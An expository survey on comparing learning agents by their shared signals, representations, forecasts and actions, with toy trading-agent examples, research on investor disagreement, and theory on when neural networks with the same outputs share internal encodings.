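# Shared signals and shared representations: comparing learning agents whose forecasts disagree equally

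## What agents can share: signals, representations, forecasts and actions

A learning agent is a system that takes in observations, turns them into forecasts or choices, and adjusts itself as results come in. Examples are a neural network that predicts share prices and a language model that decides whether to buy shares. Researchers in machine learning, neuroscience, psychology and finance often want to know how alike two such agents are. The answer depends on what they compare, because two agents can receive the same data and predict opposite things, or make identical predictions from internal workings that have little in common.

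In *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, Qiu and Han (2026) asked whether a market of AI traders becomes more fragile when the traders encode market information in the same way, even if their forecasts differ from one another as much as those of a more varied group. The question is fairly new in finance, and asking it requires distinguishing what agents observe, how they encode it, what they forecast and what they do.

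### The chain from signal to action

An agent's *signal* is the observation it receives, before any processing. For a trading agent, this might be a list of recent prices, trading volumes and volatility figures. The agent uses the signal to compute a second list of numbers, called *features*, which together make up its *representation* or *encoding*. The *readout* is a set of weights, one for each feature. The agent multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results to get its *forecast*. The *action* is what the agent then does, such as buying a hundred shares.

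An agent with signal S, features h(S) and readout θ makes the forecast f(S) = θ · h(S), where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Qiu and Han build their trading agents this way, with h(S) = φ(WS), where each agent's matrix W mixes the entries of the signal and the nonlinear function φ acts on each mixed value. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies networks without φ, in which one matrix turns the input into a hidden representation and a second turns that into the output. Networks in practical use have many more layers, so a researcher has to choose which layer to treat as the representation. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, defines a representation relative to a chosen layer and a fixed set of inputs.

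Two agents can share signals, representations, forecasts or actions. Shared signals are the easiest to establish, because an experimenter can give both agents the same data. Similarity between representations has many names. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) lists "latent space alignment", "conceptual alignment" and "representational similarity" among them, and defines it as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. Klabunde and colleagues call similarity between forecasts functional similarity. It is simpler to measure than similarity between representations, because a forecast of a 2% rise means the same thing whichever agent makes it, while the features in a representation have no such fixed meaning. Reordering an agent's features, and its weights to match, would leave the agent the same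 for every practical purpose, yet a position-by-position comparison would find a difference.

Similar readout weights alone are little evidence that two agents are alike. An agent with weights (1, 0) uses its first feature and ignores its second, so its output depends entirely on what the first feature is. Qiu and Han make a similar point about the matrix W. Agents can produce similar features over the states that matter even when their matrices differ, and quite different features even when their matrices are numerically close. Qiu and Han therefore compare what the agents compute rather than their raw parameters.

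Agents with the same forecast can still act differently. Two traders who expect the same return may place different orders because one tolerates less risk or already holds a large position. Different forecasts can also lead to the same action. If every trader buys one share when its forecast is positive and sells one when it is negative, a trader forecasting a 1% rise and a trader forecasting a 5% rise place the same order.

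*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between an asset's price and its underlying value, along with momentum, volatility and analysts' views. For each model, the paper used a regression to remove the part of its trading explained by the value gap, then compared what remained across pairs of models. This remainder was more strongly correlated among more capable models, while whether two models came from the same provider made no significant difference. All the models received the same signals, and the similarity appeared in their actions. They may have represented the scenarios alike, or represented them differently and still made similar trades, and correlations between trades cannot distinguish these possibilities.

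### Four agents with the same signals

In a small example, four agents all receive the same two numbers, x1 and x2, which could be two market indicators.

| Agent | Features | Readout | Forecast | Features when the signal is (2, 1) | Forecast when the signal is (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (x1, x2) | (1, 1) | x1 + x2 | (2, 1) | 3 |
| B | (x1 + x2, 3(x1 − x2)) | (1, 0) | x1 + x2 | (3, 3) | 3 |
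| C | x1 + x2 | 1 | x1 + x2 | 3 | 3 |
| D | (x1, x2) | (−1, −1) | −(x1 + x2) | (2, 1) | −3 |

Agent A passes the two numbers through unchanged, and its readout adds them. Agent B computes the sum as its first feature and three times the difference as its second, then gives the second a weight of zero. Agent C computes only the sum. All three make the same forecast for every signal, so comparing their forecasts cannot distinguish them.

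A, B and C represent signals differently even when their forecasts match. For example, all three forecast 3 for both (2, 1) and (1, 2). In A's features, the two signals lie about 1.4 apart. In B's, they become (3, 3) and (3, −3), which lie 6 apart, so the difference between them dominates B's encoding even though it doesn't affect B's forecast. In C's, they coincide, which also limits what C could learn next. If the task changed from forecasting the sum to forecasting x1 alone, A could use the new readout (1, 0) and B could use (1/2, 1/6). No readout would work for C, because its only feature is 3 whether x1 is 2 or 1.

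*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes this contrast in general terms, noting that models can do the same task while discarding different information that isn't needed for it. It treats representational similarity as the strictest case of functional similarity, in which the task is to reconstruct the entire input. Of the three agents, only A and B can do this task.

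Agent D has exactly the same features as A, but its readout has the opposite sign, so its forecasts do too. When A forecasts a rise of 3, D forecasts a fall of 3. They agree only in states where x1 and x2 cancel out.

A and D also show that "functionally similar" can mean two different things. On the usable-information account, two agents with the same representation are functionally similar for every task that depends on the input, so A and D would be functionally similar. This account concerns what an agent's features preserve, and D's features preserve everything needed to forecast x1 + x2. Klabunde and colleagues use the same phrase for similarity in the outputs a network actually produces, and by that standard A and D are almost as dissimilar as two agents can be. Here "shared forecasts" always refers to the forecasts agents actually make.

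Sharing signals, sharing representations and sharing forecasts are therefore different things. All four agents receive the same signals. Beyond that, A and B share only their forecasts, A and D share only their encoding, and B and D share neither. An agent that bought the ready-made sum from a data vendor, and never received x1 or x2, could have the same feature, readout and forecast as C despite having different signals.

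Braun and Saxe's group proved the general result for two-layer linear networks, which can compute the same function with different hidden representations and different functions with the same representation. Klabunde and colleagues add that if two networks produce different outputs from the same inputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the difference, as it does for A and D.

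People can differ in the same way as A and B. In *Dimensions of Disagreement*, Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) give the example of early astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe and rivals who put the Sun there. Both predicted similar positions for the planets, and they would have given nearly the same date for the next eclipse but explained it with different models of the universe. Oktar and colleagues call a difference in judgments *divergence* and a difference in internal representations *misalignment*. They regard the two as correlated in practice, though neither is necessary or sufficient for the other. They cite work in which different neural networks trained on the same data ended up with similar predictions and similar internal structure, so A and B may differ more than two trained networks usually do. But the correlation doesn't always hold. Muttenthaler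 and colleagues cite a finding that image-recognition models with better performance often match human similarity judgments less well.

### Which states count: the reference distribution

A and D disagree by 12 when the signal is (−3, −3) and agree exactly when it is (1, −1). A single measure of their disagreement must average over situations, or *states*, using weights that someone has to choose. These weights form the *reference distribution*. Similarly, two students may look equal on a test of mostly easy questions but far apart if the examiner sets mostly hard ones.

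Qiu and Han define two averages of this kind. The *forecast distance* between two agents is the square root of the average squared difference between their forecasts, where the average is taken over states under the reference distribution. The *representation distance* is calculated the same way from the distance between their feature vectors. Under every reference distribution, the forecast distance between A and B is zero, and so is the representation distance between A and D. Most other comparisons depend on how the reference distribution weights the states. Suppose (1, −1) stands for a calm day and (−3, −3) for a crash. If calm days make up 99% of the weight, the forecast distance between A and D is 1.2. If crashes make up half of it, the distance between the same two agents is about 8.5.

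The weighting can also hide differences in encoding. If x1 and x2 are equal in every state a researcher samples, B's second feature is always zero, and B's encoding contains exactly the same information as C's. The difference appears only if the sample includes a state where x1 and x2 differ. Klabunde and colleagues similarly warn that trained networks may look highly similar on one set of inputs only because those inputs were easy, and that unfamiliar inputs tend to magnify differences in output.

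Qiu and Han describe three practical choices:

- The researcher can use the states that actually occurred, which keeps the measure close to real conditions but may give too little weight to rare crises.
- A fixed grid of test states can include extremes on purpose, though someone must decide which extremes make economic sense.
- The researcher can start from an ordinary distribution and add weight to the states of interest, such as periods of market stress.

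It seems right to treat the choice of reference distribution as part of the design of the measurement, because a distance reported without it is hard to interpret. The averaged distance is also separate from *forecast disagreement* within a single state, since a group of agents can disagree a lot on average but hardly at all in the state that matters.

### Why the difference matters

In *Agents of change*, a speech for the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) warned that AI agents responding similarly to the same prompts or triggers could amplify volatility in times of stress. The risk is mostly in the future, since trading firms still use autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk work such as research. While Breeden is concerned with similar responses, Qiu and Han consider an earlier stage, where agents encode information. They suspect that trading agents with a common encoding may look diverse in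 calm markets, because their readouts differ, and then fail together in a crisis, because they all miss the same things.

Agent C shows how that could happen. Three traders who all have C's single feature, with readouts of 0.5, 1 and 2, would forecast 1, 2 and 4 when the signal is (1, 1), but all three would forecast zero when it is (4, −4). If a crash first appears as a sharp split between the two indicators, none of them can react to it, and adjusting their readouts would not help. Traders who shared A's encoding could react, because A's features keep both numbers. A common encoding therefore looks most dangerous where it leaves something out, and how often real trading systems share such an omission is an empirical question.

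Qiu and Han present their suspicion as a hypothesis. Their draft describes simulations to test it, including one that compares groups with nearly equal forecast distances but very different representation distances. It reports no results from these simulations.

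## Shared signals: when agents see the same things and still disagree

Agents A to D all receive the same two numbers, so any disagreement between them must come from what they do with those numbers. Most real agents have only some information in common. When two traders disagree, they may have seen different things or drawn different conclusions from the same things, and it is often impossible to tell which from their forecasts alone.

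### Same, correlated and public signals

Two agents have the *same observation* if their signals are identical in every state. They have *correlated observations* if one agent's signal helps to predict the other's, as when two analysts interview different employees of one company. A signal is *private* if only one agent observes it. It is *public* if every agent observes it, knows that the others do, knows that they know, and so on. Two trading programs that subscribe to the same price feed have the same observation, but it isn't public if neither knows that the other subscribes.

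*Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (2025), a paper on combining experts' forecasts, models partial overlap in what experts observe by writing the quantity to forecast as a sum of independent parts. Each part is zero on average, and there is one for each group of experts who might observe it. With two experts, Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₁₂, where only expert 1 observes X₁, only expert 2 observes X₂, and both observe X₁₂. Because the part each expert misses is zero on average, expert 1's best forecast is X₁ + X₁₂ and expert 2's is X₂ + X₁₂. The shared part cancels when one forecast is subtracted from the other, leaving X₁ − X₂.

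In this model, experts disagree only because of their private information. If each part has a variance of 1, the two forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 and a forecast distance of about 1.4. Raising the variance of the shared part to 8 increases the correlation to about 0.89 but leaves the forecast distance unchanged. Two agents can therefore share most of their information and make highly correlated forecasts without their forecasts being any closer together.

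### Why more correlated signals can leave less common ground

Awaya and Krishna (2025), in *Commonality of information and commonality of beliefs*, proved that more similar signals can make it harder for agents to act together. In their opening example, the state is equally likely to be good or bad, and two players each decide whether to pay a cost to invest. An investment returns 1 if the state is good and the other player also invests, and otherwise returns nothing.

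Each player first receives two private signals, one after the other. In the good state, each signal is good news with probability 4/5. In the bad state, every signal is bad news, so a single piece of good news proves that the state is good.

Awaya and Krishna compare two versions of this game. In one, the players' signals are independent, given the state. In the other, they are positively correlated. In each round of the good state, both players then receive good news with probability 18/25 rather than 16/25, and both receive bad news with probability 3/25 rather than 1/25. Each player's own signals are equally informative about the state in both versions.

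The important case is a player who has received one piece of good news and one piece of bad news. This player knows that the state is good, but should invest only if the other player is likely enough to know it too. With independent signals, the other player received bad news in both rounds with probability 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/25, which leaves a probability of 0.96 that the other player knows the state is good. With correlated signals, the other player received bad news with probability 1/10 in the round where this player's news was good, and 3/5 in the round where it was bad. The probability of bad news in both rounds is then 3/50, which leaves a probability of 0.94 that the other player knows the state is good.

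Suppose investing costs 0.95. With independent signals, there is an equilibrium in which every player who knows that the state is good invests. With correlated signals, a player with mixed news won't invest, because 0.94 is less than the cost. A player with two pieces of good news can then count only on a partner who also has two, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. That is also less than the cost, so nobody ever invests, even when both players have only good news.

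Although correlated signals make players with mixed news more pessimistic about each other, they also reduce disagreement about the state. In the good state, only one player learns the truth about 7.7% of the time with independent signals, compared with about 5.1% with correlated ones.

The general result is about *common p-belief*. The good state is common p-belief if everyone gives it a probability above p, everyone gives a probability above p to everyone doing so, and so on. Awaya and Krishna proved that, after enough rounds of signals like those in the example, there are values of p for which the good state can be common p-belief with the less correlated signals but not with the more correlated ones. When good news isn't conclusive, the result needs stronger conditions. It also applies only when the correlation is imperfect. If the signals were public, each player would know exactly what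 the other had seen and the problem would disappear, so correlated signals are a poor substitute for public ones.

### Different readings of the same announcement

So far, all forecasters have interpreted a given signal in the same way. In an example from *Partial Information Framework* (2015), two forecasters visit a company and receive the same information, but predict different revenues because they interpret it differently. To allow for this, the paper suggests giving each forecaster a separate probability measure, which describes how likely that forecaster thinks each combination of observations and outcomes is. Two forecasters can then disagree because they have different signals or because they apply different probability measures to the same signal.

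Economists call these two sources different *information* and different *models*. "Model" here covers everything between the signal and the forecast, including the encoding and the readout. Agents A and D have the same features and differ only in their readouts, but an economist would still say they have different models.

Public announcements are a good place to look for differences in models, because all investors can read the same figures. Kandel and Pearson (1995), in *Differential Interpretation of Public Signals and Trade in Speculative Markets*, noted that most theories of speculative trading assumed that everyone interprets public information identically. They argued that this assumption didn't fit the relationship between trading volume and share returns around announcements, and they built a model with differing interpretations that did.

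Heavy trading with little change in price is an especially useful sign of disagreement. If half of investors read an announcement as good news and half as bad news, the optimists can buy from the pessimists at roughly the old price. In *Differential interpretations and trading volume*, Bamber, Barron and Stober later found evidence for Kandel and Pearson's view that such trading reflects differing interpretations. They measured those differences using analysts' revisions to their annual earnings forecasts after a company reported quarterly results.

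Kandel and Pearson had also tested the idea on analysts' earnings forecasts, and found revisions that seemed inconsistent with identical interpretations. Suppose one analyst expects earnings of $4 a share and another expects $5, and each responds to an announcement by moving part of the way towards the figure it seems to imply. If the first analyst moves down to $3.50 and the second moves up to $5.50, they must have interpreted the announcement differently, because no single figure is both below $4 and above $5.

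Private information can look like a difference in interpretation. When a company announces a rise in unsold stock, most investors see bad news, but one who knows that a large order is about to ship may see good news. They could all have the same model and still react in opposite ways.

### How much disagreement comes from each source

Separating the two sources of disagreement is easier when investors say what method they use. In *Why Don't We Agree?*, Cookson and Niessner (2020) studied StockTwits, a social network where users post short messages about shares. Users can mark a message as bullish, if they expect the price to rise, or bearish, if they expect it to fall. Their profiles also state an investment approach, such as "technical" (mostly reading price charts) or "fundamental" (mostly studying a company's finances). According to Bhasin's (2020) summary of the paper, also titled *Why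 Don't We Agree?*, the final sample had 1,442,051 messages by 12,029 users, posted between January 2013 and September 2014.

Cookson and Niessner's November 2016 draft covers the 100 most discussed firms and five investment approaches. Each bullish message scores +1 and each bearish message −1. A text classifier labeled the messages that users had not marked as bullish or bearish. On messages that users had marked themselves, it was right 83% of the time. Cookson and Niessner then averaged the scores for each firm, day and approach. *Cross-group disagreement* is the spread between the averages of the five approaches, with more weight on approaches that have more investors. *Within-group disagreement* is the spread among investors who share an approach.

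They reason that investors with the same approach probably have similar models, so disagreement among them is more likely to reflect different information. Disagreement between approaches is more likely to reflect different models. In the published paper, overall disagreement was split evenly between the two. The share from disagreement between approaches was 54% in the June 2016 draft and 47.7% in the November draft.

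Abnormal trading volume rose four times as much with a one-standard-deviation increase in within-group disagreement as with the same increase in cross-group disagreement. Bhasin puts this ratio at 2.5 to 4. Cookson and Niessner (2023), in *Investor Disagreement*, found that the general link between disagreement and volume also held in data up to 2021.

Several checks support treating the approaches as different models. Fundamental investors wrote about earnings and technical investors about charts, while words about news and timing appeared across approaches. In the November 2016 draft, the number of messages also followed a similar pattern around earnings announcements across approaches. Fundamental investors did not post first, as they should have if technical investors were simply hearing the news later.

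Other evidence is harder to interpret. Fundamental investors' opinions responded most to earnings news, and technical investors' opinions responded most to events on price charts. Cookson and Niessner take this as a sign that investors use the approaches they state, but we would also see this pattern if the groups followed different information. A label as broad as "technical" must also cover many models, so some disagreement within each group probably comes from differences between models too.

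The small number of messages is another problem. In the November 2016 draft, the median was ten per firm per day. If ten messages fell evenly into five groups and approach made no difference, chance alone would on average put four-ninths of the variation in scores between the groups. Chance matters much less on busy days, and its effect on the published split depends on how the calculation weights quiet days. Still, I would trust the even split less than the finding that both kinds of disagreement predict trading volume.

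### Differing judgments and differing representations

Oktar and colleagues distinguish divergence (in judgments) from misalignment (in representations), which further divides the economists' category of "models". For example, the divergence between Galileo and Pope Urban VIII was the gap between the probabilities they gave to the Sun being the centre of the universe.

Misalignment helps explain why sharing data doesn't always settle a dispute. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre expected the stars to look the same size all year round, because the stars would always be equally far away. Those who put the Sun there expected the same, because they thought the stars were so distant that the Earth's movement would make no visible difference. Both sides could see that the stars did look the same size, which confirmed both views.

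Oktar and colleagues note that misalignment is much harder to detect than divergence. A single pair of judgments can reveal divergence, but detecting misalignment requires at least a pattern across many. We therefore can't tell from the StockTwits messages whether a technical and a fundamental investor who disagree about a share encode the company differently, or notice the same features and weigh them differently, as A and D do. Cross-group disagreement would include both kinds of case.

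### Noisy copies of the truth and partial views of the world

Agents' errors also depend on where their information comes from. Hong and Page (2009), in *Interpreted and generated signals*, distinguish generated signals from interpreted ones. A *generated* signal is a noisy copy of the truth, such as a reading from an imperfect instrument. An *interpreted* signal is a prediction that an agent makes from its own way of classifying the world. Wellman, Hong and Page (2012), in *The Structure of Signals*, give the example of someone who values a car by its age, mileage, type and condition, and so treats cars that match on all four as the same.

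Suppose two buyers want to know whether a used car is a good buy. With generated signals, each has a device that gives the right answer 76% of the time, and the devices' errors are independent. About 5.8% of the time, both buyers are wrong at once.

As an example of interpreted signals, suppose a car is a good buy only if its engine and body are both sound. Each is sound in 60% of cars, independently of the other. One buyer checks only the engine, the other only the body, and each predicts the more likely outcome given what they find.

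| Engine | Body | Share of cars | Good buy? | Engine-checker's prediction | Body-checker's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound | 36% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sound | Faulty | 24% | No | Yes (wrong) | No |
| Faulty | Sound | 24% | No | No | Yes (wrong) |
| Faulty | Faulty | 16% | No | No | No |

Each buyer is right 76% of the time, as each device is, but the buyers are never both wrong. Their predictions are independent, and their errors have a correlation of about −0.32. This is an instance of a general result in Hong and Page's paper, that independent interpreted signals are negatively correlated in their correctness. If both buyers checked only the engine, they would always be wrong together, on 24% of cars.

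Many economic models assume that agents' signals are independent once the truth is known. Hong and Page argue that this is a reasonable starting point for generated signals but an unlikely one for interpreted signals. The assumption fails for the two buyers because each misjudges 37.5% of the bad buys, but they never misjudge the same car. Wellman and colleagues say that it can hold for binary interpreted signals only if each agent sees all but one attribute and each misses a different one, which they call "a very unrealistic case".

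The attributes agents look at therefore have a large effect on whether they fail together. Hong, Page and Riolo (2012), in *Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy*, simulated agents that chose which attributes to use, at a cost for each one. Majority predictions were most accurate, and individual agents least accurate, when agents earned more for being right while others were wrong and couldn't copy one another.

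An "interpreted signal" has already been processed, unlike a raw observation. Sorting cars into classes is closer to an encoding, and the prediction is a forecast. The framework also leaves open whether the engine-checker cannot see the body or simply ignores it, and its predictions would be the same in either case. Wellman and colleagues describe agents who observe only some of the attributes, whereas *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), explaining the same framework, describes forecasters who receive the same information and interpret it differently.

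### Discarded or never received?

Agent C, which discards the difference x1 − x2, raises the same problem. Its counterpart, agent E, buys the sum from a data vendor and never receives x1 or x2. C and E are identical under any measure that compares only features or forecasts.

Changing the inputs doesn't help much. If x1 rises by one and x2 falls by one, neither agent's forecast changes. If both indicators rise, both forecasts rise, because the vendor's sum rises too. Corrupting only C's x1 feed would change only C's forecast, but an experimenter who can do that already knows what each agent receives.

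Retraining the agents to forecast x1 − x2 is more useful, as long as it changes the right part of them. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a variance of 1. The sum then carries no information about the difference. If the experimenter retrains only the readouts, neither agent can do better than always forecasting zero, which gives an average squared error of 2.

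The agents' results differ when the experimenter retrains their encodings as well. C gives both indicators a weight of 1 when it computes its feature. To forecast the difference, it must change the weight on x2 to −1, and ordinary training by small corrections would start by lowering that weight. C's error can then fall to zero, provided the training states include some where x1 and x2 differ. However long E trains and however it transforms the sum, its average squared error on new states will never fall below 2.

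Cripps (2024), in *Common Identification and Common Learning*, formally describes E's limitation. If an agent's signals follow the same distribution in two states, no number of signals will help it tell those states apart. Cripps calls the resulting grouping of states the agent's *identification partition*. E's partition puts (2, 1) and (1, 2) in the same group because both sum to 3. C's features also group these states together, but its signals distinguish them, so retraining can help C tell them apart.

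Cripps also shows that a group's common learning is limited by the states each agent can't tell apart. In an example with four states, the first agent can't tell state 1 from state 2, and the second can't tell state 1 from state 3. The first agent can identify state 3 with enough signals, but the two can commonly learn only whether the state is state 4. By similar reasoning, if C learned to track x1 − x2 and E still received only the sum, the difference could not become common knowledge between them.

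Passing the retraining test on new states shows that an agent's signals carried information about the difference, but an agent could fail either because its signals lacked that information or because it was poorly trained. Missing records can also delay learning. Hong and colleagues thought it implausible for agents to keep records of everything they weren't using, so in their simulation an agent that adds an attribute to its model starts again with an empty table of past results. If C had stored only past sums, it would likewise need new observations of x1 and x2 before it could learn.

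The result also depends on what counts as part of the agent. If the vendor's addition is part of E, then E receives x1 and x2 and has the same structure as C. In practice, it seems best to count only the parts that can be retrained. A trading firm that rents a fixed encoder and adjusts only the readout is then in E's position, even if the system receives raw prices every second.

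## Why the same inputs and forecasts leave the encoding open

Agents A, B and C use three different encodings to make the same forecast from the same two numbers, and infinitely many other encodings would produce it too. Even someone who knew every signal an agent received and every forecast it made would usually be unable to work out its features. Statisticians call such features *non-identifiable*, meaning that no amount of this kind of data would determine them.

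### Changing the features and undoing the change

Agent A has the features (x1, x2) and the readout (1, 1). Multiply its features by a matrix Q that has an inverse, Q⁻¹, which reverses whatever Q does. Then multiply its readout by Q⁻¹. The two changes cancel, because

θ · h = (θQ⁻¹)(Qh),

and the forecast stays the same for every signal.

Agent A becomes agent B when Q has the rows (1, 1) and (3, −3). B's readout has to undo this change by recovering x1 and x2 from B's features. The weights (1/2, 1/6) give x1, as before, and (1/2, −1/6) give x2. A's readout adds x1 and x2, so the 1/6 terms cancel and B's readout is (1, 0). For an agent with 1,000 features, Q has a million entries, and nearly every choice of entries gives another agent with identical forecasts.

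The effect on the encoding can be large. Agents with features (x1 + x2, k(x1 − x2)) and readout (1, 0) all forecast x1 + x2, for any number k. Setting k to 3 gives B, and setting it to 0 gives C with an extra feature that is always zero.

Researchers often compare encodings through a *similarity matrix*, a table with one row and one column for each state. They calculate each entry by multiplying the matching features of two states and adding the products. For the signals (2, 1) and (1, 2), the entry is 9 − k². Dividing by the product of the two feature vectors' lengths gives a score of (9 − k²)/(9 + k²), which is 1 for C and 0 for B. The score is 0.8 when k is 1, the same as for A, and it approaches −1 as k grows. An agent's encoding can therefore make these two states look identical, unrelated or nearly opposite, while its forecast for both stays at 3.

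### Which parts of the signal the task leaves free

An invertible Q never discards information, so it cannot turn A into C. To describe every solution, including those like C, Braun and colleagues divided the ways a signal can vary into three kinds. The sum x1 + x2 is *relevant* because the forecast depends on it. The difference x1 − x2 is *irrelevant* because it varied during training but doesn't help with the forecast. If the agents also received a third number, x3, which measured stress in credit markets and was zero throughout their training, any change in x3 would be *unobserved*.

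The sum x1 + x2 has to reach the readout in some form, but an agent can drop, keep or magnify the difference x1 − x2. It can even mix the difference into the feature that carries the sum, as long as the readout can subtract it again. For example, an agent with features (2x1, x1 − x2) and readout (1, −1) still forecasts x1 + x2, because 2x1 is the sum plus the difference and the readout subtracts the difference. An agent whose only feature is 2x1 could not make this forecast, because it has no second feature to subtract. Training does not constrain how an agent responds to x3.

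Braun and colleagues then defined four classes of solution for two-layer linear networks. All four reach the lowest possible training error, but they differ in what else they minimise. Here, "size" means the sum of squares.

| Class of solution | What it also minimises | Similarity matrix over the training states |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Almost any |
| Least-squares | Size of the combined map from signal to forecast | Almost any |
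| Minimum representation norm | Size of the features on the training data, plus size of the readout | Unique |
| Minimum weight norm | Size of the encoding weights, plus size of the readout | Unique |

Braun and colleagues showed how much the encoding can vary within the first two classes by using a task in which a network learns where items belong in a hierarchy. They found weights that solved the task perfectly while the items' features, plotted as points, traced the outline of an elephant. This network's similarity matrix had a lot of structure, but none of it came from the hierarchy. With a minimum representation norm, items closer together in the hierarchy had more similar features. With a minimum weight norm, the similarities reflected both the hierarchy and the input data. Braun and colleagues call an encoding *task-specific* if the training data fully determine its similarity matrix,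 and *task-agnostic* if the matrix also depends on which solution the network has.

When an agent has only one number to forecast, a task-specific encoding is simple. If that number is x1 + x2, where x1 and x2 are independent and each has a variance of 1, the minimum-weight-norm agent encodes only x1 + x2. It could use a single feature, 0.84(x1 + x2), with a readout of 1.19, or spread the same quantity over many features, and the similarity matrix would be the same.

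Even a unique similarity matrix does not determine an agent's forecasts. An agent with the same feature and a readout of −1.19 has the smallest possible weights for forecasting −(x1 + x2). The two agents have the same similarity matrix and opposite forecasts, like A and D. Minimizing the representation norm also does not determine the response to x3, because x3 was always zero during training. Two such agents could have the same similarity matrix and make the same forecasts in every training state, but make different forecasts on the first day of a credit crisis.

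Comparisons between networks are hard to interpret without knowing which class each network belongs to. Braun and colleagues let each network drift at random among solutions that compute the same function as it started with, and tracked the correlation between the networks' similarity matrices. If at least one network was task-agnostic, the correlation varied unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function. The correlation stayed constant between task-specific networks, but a minimum representation norm network and a minimum weight norm network did not match perfectly even when they computed the same function.

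### Which pressures settle the encoding

Trained networks often do have encodings that reflect their task, so something seems to favour them. Braun and colleagues tested three possible advantages.

Good performance on new data is no evidence that two agents encode their signals alike. In an analysis of which solutions to a first dataset do best on a second, the second dataset affected only how the network responds to inputs that the first one lacked. For example, if the second dataset includes credit crises and shows that x3 should have a weight of 2, the best agents forecast x1 + x2 + 2x3, but they can still encode the difference x1 − x2 in any way.

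Requiring robustness to noise in the signals doesn't determine the encoding either. The extra error from noise depends only on the combined map from signal to forecast, which is the same for A, B and C. If each indicator picks up independent noise with variance σ², each agent's average squared error rises by 2σ². Selecting for robustness to this noise narrows the solutions to the least-squares class, which still allows almost any similarity matrix.

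Suppose instead that the noise is in the agent's own weights. An error in a readout weight raises the loss more if the feature it multiplies is large, and an error in an encoding weight raises it more if the readout amplifies it. The expected loss therefore grows with the size of the features plus the size of the readout, and only solutions with a minimum representation norm minimize this total. If the two parts count equally and x1 and x2 are again independent with a variance of 1, the total is 4 for A, 21 for B and 3 for C. The minimum is about 2.83, for the agent with the feature 0.84(x1 + x2). B's total is high because its second feature is large. That feature has no effect while its readout weight is exactly zero, but any error in that weight makes the feature affect the forecast.

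Of the three pressures, only robustness to noise in the weights selects task-specific encodings. Braun and colleagues suggest that training methods which favour small weights could have the same effect, but they describe this as a bias of particular methods rather than a general principle. Because their analysis makes no assumption about how a network learns, it shows which encodings are possible and the trade-offs of each, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces each class.

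### Nonlinear networks still have room to vary

The argument with Q assumes the network is linear. In Qiu and Han's trading agents, the nonlinear function φ acts on each mixed value separately, so a readout generally cannot undo a change made before φ. A common choice of φ is the *ReLU*, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged.

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, studied networks with one nonlinear layer. They proved that a broad class of changes to the weights, all of which leave the network's function intact, affect the features in only three ways:

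- Adding features whose effects on the output cancel out, or which have a readout weight of zero.
- Duplicating a feature and dividing its readout weight among the copies.
- Scaling a feature and adjusting its readout weight to compensate. With ReLU, any positive factor will do.

These operations can change the similarity matrix greatly. Theiss and colleagues compared a network's matrix with a fixed reference, which could come from another network or from brain recordings, and asked what correlations the network could reach without changing its function. The range of correlations widens as the network gains features, up to a limit that doesn't depend on what the network computes. When there are few test inputs relative to the length of each signal, the widest range is from almost −1 to almost 1. With ten test inputs and signals of at least nine numbers, 44 features beyond the minimum are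 normally enough to reach it.

They also trained networks with only two ReLU features to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Training produced six different solutions, which fell into two families with almost uncorrelated similarity matrices. These families compute different functions that agree on the four input combinations. With more features, networks could have almost uncorrelated matrices while computing the same function everywhere.

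As in the linear case, minimizing the weights can remove this freedom. Under certain conditions, which all six solutions meet, the network with the smallest weights has no spare features, and each remaining feature counts toward the similarity matrix in proportion to its contribution to the output. That matrix is unique and does not depend on the network's width. Braun and colleagues had reached similar conclusions about nonlinear networks by rebuilding trained ones.

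### When agreement at the output forces agreement upstream

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) proved theorems that seem to support the opposite conclusion. They formalised Cao and Yamins's 2024 proposal that a harder task has fewer solutions, so any two solutions are more likely to be alike.

Their theorems use two kinds of alignment between the values that enter φ at a given layer in two networks. The networks are *weakly aligned* if a linear map, plus a constant, converts one's values into the other's without losing information. They are *strongly aligned* if their individual units match one to one, apart from rescaling. The features of A and B are weakly aligned, since Q converts one into the other, but not strongly aligned, because each of B's features mixes both of A's.

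The first theorem shows that weak alignment at two neighbouring layers forces strong alignment between the units the task uses. With ReLU, each unit switches on where its input crosses zero, so the values at the next layer bend there. A linear map that loses no information can stretch or tilt the surface on either side of a bend, but it can't remove or move the bend. If one network's values bend only where x1 = 0 and another's only where x1 + x2 = 0, no such map can relate their next layers. Weak alignment at both layers therefore means the bends coincide, and two units that bend in the same place must be scaled copies of each other.

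A unit counts as used if the data cross its bend and the next layer responds to it. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by how many used units a layer needs to solve it. If a task needs at least 60 and the layer has 100, at least 60% of the units must match. If the layer has 1,000, the guarantee drops to 6%.

The second theorem needs weak alignment only at the final layer. From there, alignment spreads backwards layer by layer, which Yamins and Nayebi call *zippering*. At each step, a difference between the units would make the next layer's values differ too, and eventually the outputs, so units behind matching outputs have to match. The proof covers networks that use ReLU or softplus, a smooth version of it, and makes several assumptions:

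- Every layer compared is *minimal*, meaning roughly that none of its units is redundant.
- The weights don't fall in an exceptional set, which has zero volume in the space of all possible weights.
- The networks are weakly aligned at the final layer exactly, though another version of the theorem allows for small errors.

Training does not choose weights at random, so the exceptional set's zero volume does not guarantee that training will avoid it. Yamins and Nayebi see no immediate reason why training would favour that set, but leave the question to future work.

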